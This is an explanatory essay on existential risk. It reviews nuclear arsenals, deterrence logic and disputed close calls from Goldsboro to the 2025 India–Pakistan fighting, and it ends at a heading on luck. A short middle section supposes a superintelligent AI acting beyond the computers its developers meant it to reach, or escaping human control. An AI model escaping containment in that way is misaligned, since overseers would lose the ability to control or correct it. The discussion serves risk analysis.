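# Dangerous technologies and human survival: what the nuclear record shows, what superintelligence could add, and how certain containment can be

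## What makes a technology a threat to human survival?

For most of human history, anything that could have wiped out the species came from nature, such as an asteroid or a pandemic. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, date the change to 1945, when the atomic bomb introduced a human-made danger. Researchers have since added biological warfare, climate change and artificial intelligence to the list, though they disagree about how strong the case is for each. Nuclear weapons have by far the longest record, with eight decades of arsenals, crises and treaties, so arguments about newer technologies often start from them.

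### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover, such as one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

A disaster that killed 90 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would leave about 800 million survivors, as many people as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. They would still have libraries, tools, seed and people who knew how to use them, so they could rebuild, though it might take centuries. A disaster that killed everyone would cause 800 million more deaths, an increase of only a ninth, but nobody would remain to rebuild and no later generations would live. Those 800 million deaths are the whole difference for someone who thinks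 that only present people matter morally, while someone who also counts future lives will see a difference far larger than the 7.2 billion deaths in the first disaster.

The line between the categories depends on whether humanity can recover, not on how many people die. If the 800 million could never rebuild, their disaster would be existential too. Some outcomes in which nobody dies would also be existential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a complete and lasting halt to invention might count as an existential catastrophe.

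Much of that paper uses a lower threshold, which Bostrom calls civilisational devastation. He defines this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. An argument that devastation is likely therefore does not prove that extinction is. The difference matters for nuclear war, because Vold and Harris report that experts consider it relatively unlikely to cause human extinction.

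### From fission to twelve thousand warheads

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, on a walk he took because he was annoyed by a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split uranium nuclei with neutrons, which provided a material for Szilard's chain reaction. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The United States built the first bombs in the Manhattan Project, tested one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. Its monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Spies inside the American project had helped, but Bostrom judges that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

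Hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei, came next. The United States exploded its first such device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The world's arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,300 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). A year earlier, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, a 1987 treaty then eliminated a whole category of missiles, and the 1991 START I treaty cut long-range forces. Most of the reduction since the peak came in the 1990s.

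Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table gives Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for 2026. The military stockpile includes the warheads that armed forces could use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
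| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same world totals. It adds that states keep about 4,012 warheads on missiles or with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year, though part of that increase comes from a revised estimate for Russia rather than new weapons.

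No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without caps for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported. Inspections had already stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023, although both governments said they still kept to the limits.

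Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits, and Donald Trump turned him down. The Kremlin said in February that both sides wanted new talks soon, but by December there were none, as Daryl Kimball complains in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and China still refuses three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

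Some older arrangements for reducing nuclear risk survive. Russia and the United States still notify each other of missile launches and staff risk-reduction centres around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has almost no such arrangements with the United States.

### Easier destruction and stronger incentives

A technology is destabilising if it makes mass destruction easier or gives actors stronger reasons to cause it. Bostrom illustrates both with examples from nuclear physics and nuclear strategy.

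A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so difficult and expensive to produce that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to make one. Nuclear explosions could then happen without any government wanting a war. If a billion people could make a bomb and one in a million chose to set one off, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity or for extortion, a thousand bombs would go off.

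Incentives to use a weapon can be dangerous even when very few actors hold it, because they influence ordinary, self-interested leaders. Early in the Cold War, each superpower could hope to destroy much of the other's nuclear force on the ground if it attacked first. Bostrom notes that American war plans of the time leaned much further towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis than later plans did. Guarding uranium keeps bombs away from a lone fanatic, but it does nothing to reassure two armed governments that each expect the other to attack, so the two dangers need different remedies. Bostrom builds on both in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued technological development will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

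### Deterrence and the minutes before impact

A first strike here means an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, each can expect ruin if it attacks, and strategists call this mutual deterrence or mutually assured destruction.

The incentive to strike first depends heavily on whether the enemy's weapons would survive the strike. Let *S* be the loss a country suffers if its enemy strikes first, *F* the loss it suffers from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and *q* the probability its leader assigns to an imminent enemy attack. The expected loss from waiting is *q* × *S*, so a leader who cares only about limiting expected loss will strike when *q* exceeds *F*/*S*. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons,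 *F* might be a tenth of *S*, and a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. If the enemy's weapons would survive, *F* is close to *S*, and the leader must be almost certain that an attack is coming. When both sides' weapons are vulnerable, each leader's fear also increases the other's, because each knows the other is making the same calculation. Real leaders weigh much else, including the horror of the act, so the formula shows only that vulnerable weapons increase the pressure to strike first.

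By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles contributed most, because planners believed no attacker could find and sink them all at once. Bostrom lists the drawbacks of the alternatives. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was costly and raised the risk of accidents. Hardened underground silos protect missiles, but a country that builds enough of them also gains enough missiles to threaten the other side's silos.

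Another response to the fear of losing those missiles is launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites and radars take some of that time to detect and confirm the launch. Officers must then reach the leader and explain the options, and crews need several minutes to carry out an order. By the usual estimates, an American president would have at most ten minutes to decide, and less if the missiles came from a nearby submarine.

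A working warning system can support deterrence by letting a government launch its missiles before they are hit, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. But launching on warning also means that a false alarm could start a war, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The pressure to launch quickly is one reason why Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, hold that the world has been lucky in its close calls, events that raised the chance of nuclear use or detonation without leading to it. Critics of launch on warning rely heavily on the argument that a government with submarines safely at sea can wait for proof of an attack.

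### Superintelligence and the two meanings of containment

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The term describes ability and doesn't imply consciousness or malice. Vold and Harris blame Hollywood for focusing attention on machines that consciously decide to destroy people.

No superintelligence exists. But by late 2026 a single leading model can write software, do research-level mathematics and find security flaws, often as well as specialists, and can work on some tasks for hours without help. Vold and Harris's 2021 description of AI as a set of systems each limited to its own domain is therefore out of date. Leading models are still unreliable on long, open-ended projects, and people still set the direction of research.

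"Containing" such a technology can mean containment of spread, which is keeping it in few hands, or containment of a system, which is keeping an experiment, organism or AI system from having effects outside the limits set for it. Success at one does not bring success at the other, as the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo showed in 1954. The test was secret, and very few governments could have attempted it. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would take part in the reaction. The other isotope contributed even more energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion, and its fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

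Containment of AI's spread fails if a thief copies a model. Even without a theft, containment of the system itself fails if the model acts on computers its developers meant to keep out of its reach.

### The argument in numbered premises

Vold and Harris set out the best-known argument about AI and human survival in explicit steps. Its conclusion is only that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. The argument that runs from the nuclear record to superintelligence has a stronger conclusion, about how likely a catastrophe is. Scholars dispute every premise of this argument, and its conclusion depends on some premises more than others. If humanity's survival since 1945 owed little to luck, the case would be weaker, but a new technology could still prove harder to live with than nuclear weapons. If the protection AI brings outweighed its dangers, the conclusion would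 fail regardless of the nuclear record.

1. Since 1945 humanity has been able to devastate itself, and it has several times come near to a nuclear war that nobody planned.
2. Its escape owed a good deal to luck, so survival so far is weak evidence that it will survive similar dangers in future.
3. Continued technological development will add new means of mass destruction or new incentives to use them, and some of these could cause an existential catastrophe even if nuclear war could not.
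4. Superintelligence would add such dangers faster, or put them into more hands, or escape human control and become one itself.
5. The protective uses of advancing technology, AI included, will not reliably offset the added danger.
6. Neither containment of spread nor containment of a system can be made certain enough, given that nobody could repair a failure afterwards.
7. Therefore building superintelligence would, on balance, raise the risk of existential catastrophe to a level that humanity should not accept.

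## How close has the world come to nuclear war?

The first premise of that argument is that humanity has several times come close to a nuclear war that nobody planned. Few people doubt that bombers have crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, or that warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening. Historians argue about how many more steps separated each failure from an explosion, and whether the people involved would have taken them. The answer depends largely on the kind of failure. A bomb that falls out of an aircraft can go off without anyone deciding to detonate it, while a false alarm can start a war only if several officers, and usually a head of government, believe it.

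The evidence also varies by country. American agencies have released engineering reports, cables and inquiries on many of their failures. Documents on Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent" (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*), so historians of the Soviet arsenal rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is still fairly confident that researchers know of the most serious Soviet incidents, but nobody can say the same of incidents in China or North Korea.

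### Thirteen cases of near use

Lewis and Pelopidas compiled one of the best-known lists of close calls for the London institute Chatham House. They included cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. This excluded weapons accidents, however serious. It also excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought each side had escalated as a deliberate hedge, and the suggestion that the United States considered giving France nuclear weapons during the siege of Dien Bien Phu.

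Thirteen cases remained, spanning October 1962 to October 2002. Four come from the Cuban missile crisis and the weeks after it. In Lewis and Pelopidas's classification, an escalating conflict contributed to five of the thirteen and errors in warning systems caused three. The others include a misread military exercise and an attempted coup. Lewis and Pelopidas warn that there may be many more cases that aren't publicly known, and that the United States and Britain shouldn't be considered more reckless than other states merely because they release more information. The political scientist Andrew Bennett similarly argues that secrecy leaves every public list biased and incomplete, so the known cases give only a minimum.

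The French analyst Bruno Tertrais thinks the usual lists exaggerate the danger. His *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) reviewed alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since 1945, rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. He often agrees with Lewis and Pelopidas on the facts but interprets them differently. When an officer refuses to believe an alarm, Lewis and Pelopidas see an individual who prevented disaster, sometimes by breaking the rules, while Tertrais sees the care that people in that job usually take. Choosing between these readings requires asking what would have happened if the officer had believed the alarm.

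### Accidents with weapons

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. Two hydrogen bombs fell from the wreck, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

To drop such a bomb on purpose, the crew first turned a switch in the cockpit from "safe" to "arm". As the bomb left the aircraft, rods pulled out of its casing, starting a timer and activating the batteries. A parachute then slowed the fall, and a fuse was meant to fire the weapon when it hit the ground. At Goldsboro, the disintegrating aircraft pulled the rods out of one bomb as a deliberate release would have. The parachute opened, the timer ran, and on landing the fuse sent its firing signal. The bomb didn't explode because the arming switch was still on "safe".

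Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the bomb, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memorandum that became public in 2013. He wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He also thought it credible that a short circuit could have armed the bomb as the aircraft broke up. The second bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb buried itself in a muddy field. Recovery teams found its switch in the "arm" position, though later analysis concluded that the impact had moved the switch and wrecked its contacts.

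The evidence on Goldsboro is unusually good because it comes from the engineers who examined the parts, but it is still unclear how likely a short circuit was. A safety device worked exactly as designed, but it was the last of several, and the others had failed. An explosion would have killed a great many Americans, but it wouldn't necessarily have started a war. Podvig judges that an accidental detonation would in most cases probably not lead to nuclear escalation.

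Militaries have continued to mishandle nuclear weapons in less dramatic ways. Lewis and Pelopidas relate that in the early 1960s, NATO handlers unloading a nuclear weapon from an aircraft mistakenly pulled out its arming wires, which began the arming sequence. In August 2007, a B-52 flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, apparently without the crew knowing that the missiles carried warheads.

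On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, at a time when both India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons. The missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile throughout its flight and did not fire back. An agreement obliges the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and Pakistan complained that India had failed to warn it at once. The danger is hard to judge, because this was a single missile in peacetime, and Pakistani officers might have interpreted the same radar track differently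 during a war.

### False warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American-Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Someone had fed test data for a simulated attack into the live warning system. According to *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the president's emergency command aircraft took off. Officers then checked the radars directly and found no missiles.

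William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, remembered a watch officer waking him that night to report 200 missiles in flight. But according to *Cuban Missile Crisis, a misplaced tape* (Meyer, 2022), the officer already believed that the computer was wrong. This supports the sceptics, since the officer doubted the alarm before it reached anyone who could advise the president. Declassified documents confirm that the alarm happened. They include a State Department cable relaying a message in which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked Jimmy Carter what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

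The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers continually sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, and the number kept changing. The fault recurred three days later. According to the familiar account, a military assistant called President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 220 missiles, then called again to correct the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that no other system had detected anything.

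The chip failure is better documented than those calls, for which the evidence comes from later recollection. Lewis and Pelopidas say only that Brzezinski was preparing to inform Carter, whereas Kimball says he was about to recommend retaliation. Kimball also blames simulation software for the June alarm. Such software caused the 1979 alarm, but the Pentagon's investigation traced the June failure to the chip.

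Both times, the United States was protected because its satellites and radars were separate from the computers that had gone wrong. NORAD handled doubtful signals in conferences at three levels. Between 1977 and 1983 it held 43 to 255 conferences a year at the lowest level, mostly over routine events, and no more than two a year at the middle level, which brought in senior commanders. As far as anyone knows, it has never called one at the highest level, which brings in the president. Both alarms therefore went further than ordinary glitches but stopped short of a decision to launch. A fault that affected the sensors themselves would have been harder to catch, and the most famous Soviet alarm involved one.

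Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for Soviet warning satellites, when the system signalled the launch of five American missiles. Petrov doubted it because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and the visual check showed no exhaust trails. He reported the alarm to his superiors as false, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later said that sunlight reflected from the Earth had probably triggered the satellite's warning.

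Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world, but accounts of what he did differ. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig says, as do Lewis and Pelopidas, that he reported the alarm to his superiors and told them it was false. The difference affects how much depended on him, because a higher command post that knew of the alarm could have judged it independently. Lewis and Pelopidas acknowledge that someone further up might also have concluded that it was false.

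Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure makes an immediate war look even less likely. A validated alarm went to the General Staff, whose duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a preliminary command that connected the circuits for transmitting a launch order. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out such an order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders would decide whether to fire only after receiving that proof, and Podvig thinks they might have dismissed even one explosion as an accident.

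The five missiles didn't exist, so there would have been no explosion to detect. If the Soviet leadership had followed its own procedure, a mistake by Petrov would have led to a frightening telephone call but not to war. However, Podvig acknowledges that the system made it technically possible to fire on warning alone, and his description of it comes largely from retired insiders. Petrov's alarm therefore brought the world close to nuclear war only if frightened leaders would have departed from their plans, and nobody can now establish whether they would have.

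The Norwegian rocket launch of 25 January 1995 raises a similar question. Scientists at the Andøya range launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket built to study the northern lights and much larger than any Norway had used before. On Russian radar it looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Officers worried that a single warhead might explode high above Russia and blind its radars ahead of a larger attack. Within minutes an aide brought Boris Yeltsin one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. Yeltsin and the chief of the General Staff talked by telephone as they followed the rocket's track, until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

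Norway had sent Russia a letter on 21 December 1994 giving the launch site, landing zone and range of dates, but most likely nobody passed it on to the radar crews. Lewis and Pelopidas class the incident as mistaken identity by equipment that otherwise worked properly. It is the only well-documented case of a false warning reaching a president with his nuclear briefcase open. But relations with the United States were fairly good, and one rocket over the Arctic didn't resemble a full attack. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) examines the Petrov alarm, the Able Archer exercise and the 1995 rocket together, partly to compare how the security environment affected decision-makers.

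The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating may also offer less protection than it did. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data that missiles have been launched against Russia as grounds for using nuclear weapons. In 2024, Russia added a massive launch of other air and space weapons to those grounds. Podvig suspects that such statements are meant partly to keep an attacker guessing, and that the underlying procedure has changed little.

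Spies can raise false alarms too. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who worked for British and American intelligence, was to warn his handlers of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, each with three short breaths and no words. The KGB arrested him in October 1962, and the calls came in November. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence's Moscow station, guessed that the KGB had extracted the code and did not tell London or Washington, although he was supposed to. The CIA did report the call it received to superiors, who made further checks. The caution shown in both cases is a reason to doubt that one message would have started a war, even so soon after the missile crisis.

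### Weapons that officers could fire themselves

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was probably 27 October 1962, when leaders on both sides had lost close control of some of their own forces. The crisis had begun after the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) questions how serious the threat was. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, but Khrushchev did not have close control of the Soviet submarine B-59.

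B-59 was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba, each carrying at least one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had told Moscow that its ships would drop practice depth charges to make submarines surface, but nobody relayed the message to the captains. When charges exploded around B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought a war might already have begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, Savitsky said, "We will die, but we will sink them all." In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, who held the same rank as Savitsky, calmed him down with help from the political officer, and the submarine surfaced.

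The evidence is thin for the common additional claim that a launch needed the agreement of three officers and that Arkhipov alone refused. Lewis and Pelopidas say that three officers on B-59 had to agree, and that captains could fire if depth charges broke the hull or if their submarine came under fire on the surface. That description of the orders comes from the memory of Ryurik Ketov, captain of the submarine B-4. According to other accounts, nobody could use the nuclear torpedo without an order from Moscow.

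Witnesses also differ on when the danger arose. Orlov said Savitsky's outburst came while B-59 was under water, during the depth charging. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired close to the hull. A captain who took that for an attack might have dived at once and then used his weapons. The historian Serhii Plokhy follows a similar version, in which Savitsky ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare a torpedo, but Arkhipov then noticed that an American ship was signalling an apology.

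Angry words in a hot, damaged submarine don't prove an intention to fire, either. On another of the four, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov did order his torpedoes made ready, but mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for timidity. It is much less doubtful that crews had the means to fire. Podvig notes that the Soviet navy handed nuclear weapons over to a ship's crew when it deployed them, and that Soviet weapons of the period had no electronic locks. If the officers aboard had agreed to fire, no device controlled from Moscow would have stopped them.

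On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby took off in an American U-2 spy plane to collect air samples near the North Pole after a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he flew into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles before they had to refuel. The Alaskan command sent two F-102 fighters to find him and bring him home. Because American forces were on heightened alert, these fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but a pilot alone in his cockpit could fire one by pressing a few buttons.

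Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace, and the American and Soviet fighters never met. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber. His letter and the records of that morning's White House meeting make this one of the best-documented episodes of the crisis. Even if the fighters had exchanged nuclear missiles over Alaska, it is doubtful that a wider nuclear war would have followed, because neither leader would have been obliged to attack the other's cities.

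Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told his military chiefs on 27 October to avoid visible preparations that might alarm the Soviet Union. V-bomber crews nevertheless remember sitting in their cockpits for some hours that afternoon, ready to take off within five minutes. The official record gives a lower state of readiness. The head of Bomber Command could order certain alert measures without asking ministers, but Lewis and Pelopidas found no sign that he acted against their wishes. The bombers returned to 15 minutes' readiness the same day.

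Control can also fail at the top. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear forces for about three days, and some of them held the other two launch briefcases. The defence minister, one of the plotters, ordered the armed forces to increased readiness. The nuclear commanders later insisted that they had never lost control of the weapons, and one insider recalled that they did everything they could to keep things calm. No one is known to have tried to launch a weapon, so the episode was more a dangerous gap in authority than an approach to war.

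### The Able Archer dispute

A government may suspect that an opponent's military exercise is cover for a real attack. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes a scenario in which fighting spread from Yemen, Syria and Iran until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and NATO then went to war in central Europe. Unlike earlier versions, the 1983 exercise followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe and tested new release procedures.

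The timing was bad. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence was already collecting signs that the West was preparing to strike first, under a project called RYaN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. On 8 or 9 November Moscow cabled its intelligence stations that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported Soviet fears to his handlers.

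Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe went to a higher state of alert. American documents released in February 2021 indicate that the commander of Soviet air units in Poland ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, concludes from the release that top Soviet leaders thought the exercise was real and that the two sides had come closer to nuclear war than historians knew. When Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, learned of the Soviet activity, he advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

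Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the story of a near-war. He found in archives across the former Soviet bloc that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. He also argues that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, did not expect an American attack. In 1981, as head of the KGB, Andropov had told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". In June 1983 he warned a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation, and called that danger a common foe. Miles accepts that the Western officials who recorded a near-miss sincerely believed it had happened, but says they were wrong.

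The two sides are partly answering different questions. No known Soviet document shows that the leadership expected an attack in November 1983 or considered pre-empting one, and surviving senior figures denied that it did. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked in the General Staff at the time, said that nobody there thought a strike was imminent. This is good evidence against Kaplan's claim about the top leaders, but weaker evidence about commanders in Poland and East Germany, who could have misread an American counter-alert whatever Andropov believed. Some Soviet records remain closed, and because Andropov was in hospital, important conversations may have gone unrecorded.

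American intelligence was divided as well. A 1984 estimate found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) used a declassified air force report to show that the historian Gordon Barrass had the wrong dates for the exercise. Maloney suggests that attention has focused on the wrong month, and that accidents in the Soviet nuclear forces over the following two years were possibly the greater threat.

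An Indian military exercise caused a scare between India and Pakistan in the winter of 1986–87, before either had openly declared itself a nuclear power. For the exercise, called Brasstacks, India moved 400,000 troops to within 100 miles of the border without fully notifying Pakistan, which responded with exercises and troop movements. The two countries used their crisis hotline only after the American ambassador stepped in. Lewis and Pelopidas report evidence that India's army chief hoped to provoke a war in which he could destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme, though historians dispute this.

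### Threats and preparations in real wars

In other cases the danger came from people deliberately considering nuclear weapons rather than from a machine failure. Early in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when Israel was losing ground, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear "demonstration". Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of her advisers, gave this account in an interview 35 years later. Even if he remembered accurately, Dayan was asking only for the option to set off an explosion as a warning.

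The evidence from the Kargil war of 1999 is just as contested. Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and India was fighting to drive them out. Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that the Pakistani army was preparing its nuclear weapons. Sharif later said he had known nothing about it. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear forces were not yet operational, so any such preparation was impossible. Sharif agreed to withdraw his forces from the Indian side. The last case on Lewis and Pelopidas's list is the standoff that followed an attack by gunmen on India's parliament in December 2001. The two countries kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months.

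Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived fears of deliberate nuclear use in Europe. By one count circulated in the media, Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Perkovich (2026) dismisses most of them as frightening rhetoric with no change in the status of Russian forces. He makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when Ukrainian troops were breaking through Russian lines. Public and secret evidence at the time indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of short-range nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainian advance.

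American officials warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons, and China and India publicly opposed their use. The front also stabilised after Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows which of these mattered, or whether Vladimir Putin ever came close to deciding to use a nuclear weapon. American officials said at the time that they had seen no warheads moving out of storage. Autumn 2022 was therefore a case of serious preparation at most, and the intelligence about it remains largely secret.

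In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May, the last day, India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had taken place. A ceasefire began that afternoon. Donald Trump has repeatedly said that he prevented a nuclear war. India's foreign secretary told legislators that the fighting had stayed conventional and that Pakistan had sent no nuclear signal. No public evidence shows that either side readied a warhead, but a commander at the nuclear headquarters had little time to work out what the missiles landing nearby were aimed at.

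| Case | What failed | What stopped it | Degree of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Bomber broke up; one bomb went through most of its firing sequence | Arming switch left on "safe" | Low on facts; moderate on odds |
| B-59, 1962 | Captain out of contact and under depth charges | Arkhipov and other officers | High: testimony conflicts |
| U-2 over Chukotka, 1962 | Navigation error; nuclear missiles under pilots' control | Fighters never met | Low on facts |
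| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in the live warning system | Radars showed no missiles | Low on facts; moderate on danger |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty computer chip | Other sensors showed nothing | Low on the fault; moderate on the telephone calls |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites reported five missiles | Petrov's judgement; further steps remained | High on danger |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Soviet units reacted to an exercise | No American counter-alert; exercise ended | Very high |
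| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Notice never reached the radar crews | Tracking showed it would miss Russia | Moderate |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan reportedly prepared weapons | Clinton's pressure; withdrawal | High on the preparations |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Accidental launch during maintenance | No warhead; Pakistani restraint | Low on facts |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russian commanders considered nuclear use | Unknown; warnings and a steadier front may have helped | High |
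| India–Pakistan, 2025 | Strikes near a nuclear headquarters | Ceasefire | High on any nuclear element |

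## How much of that survival was luck?

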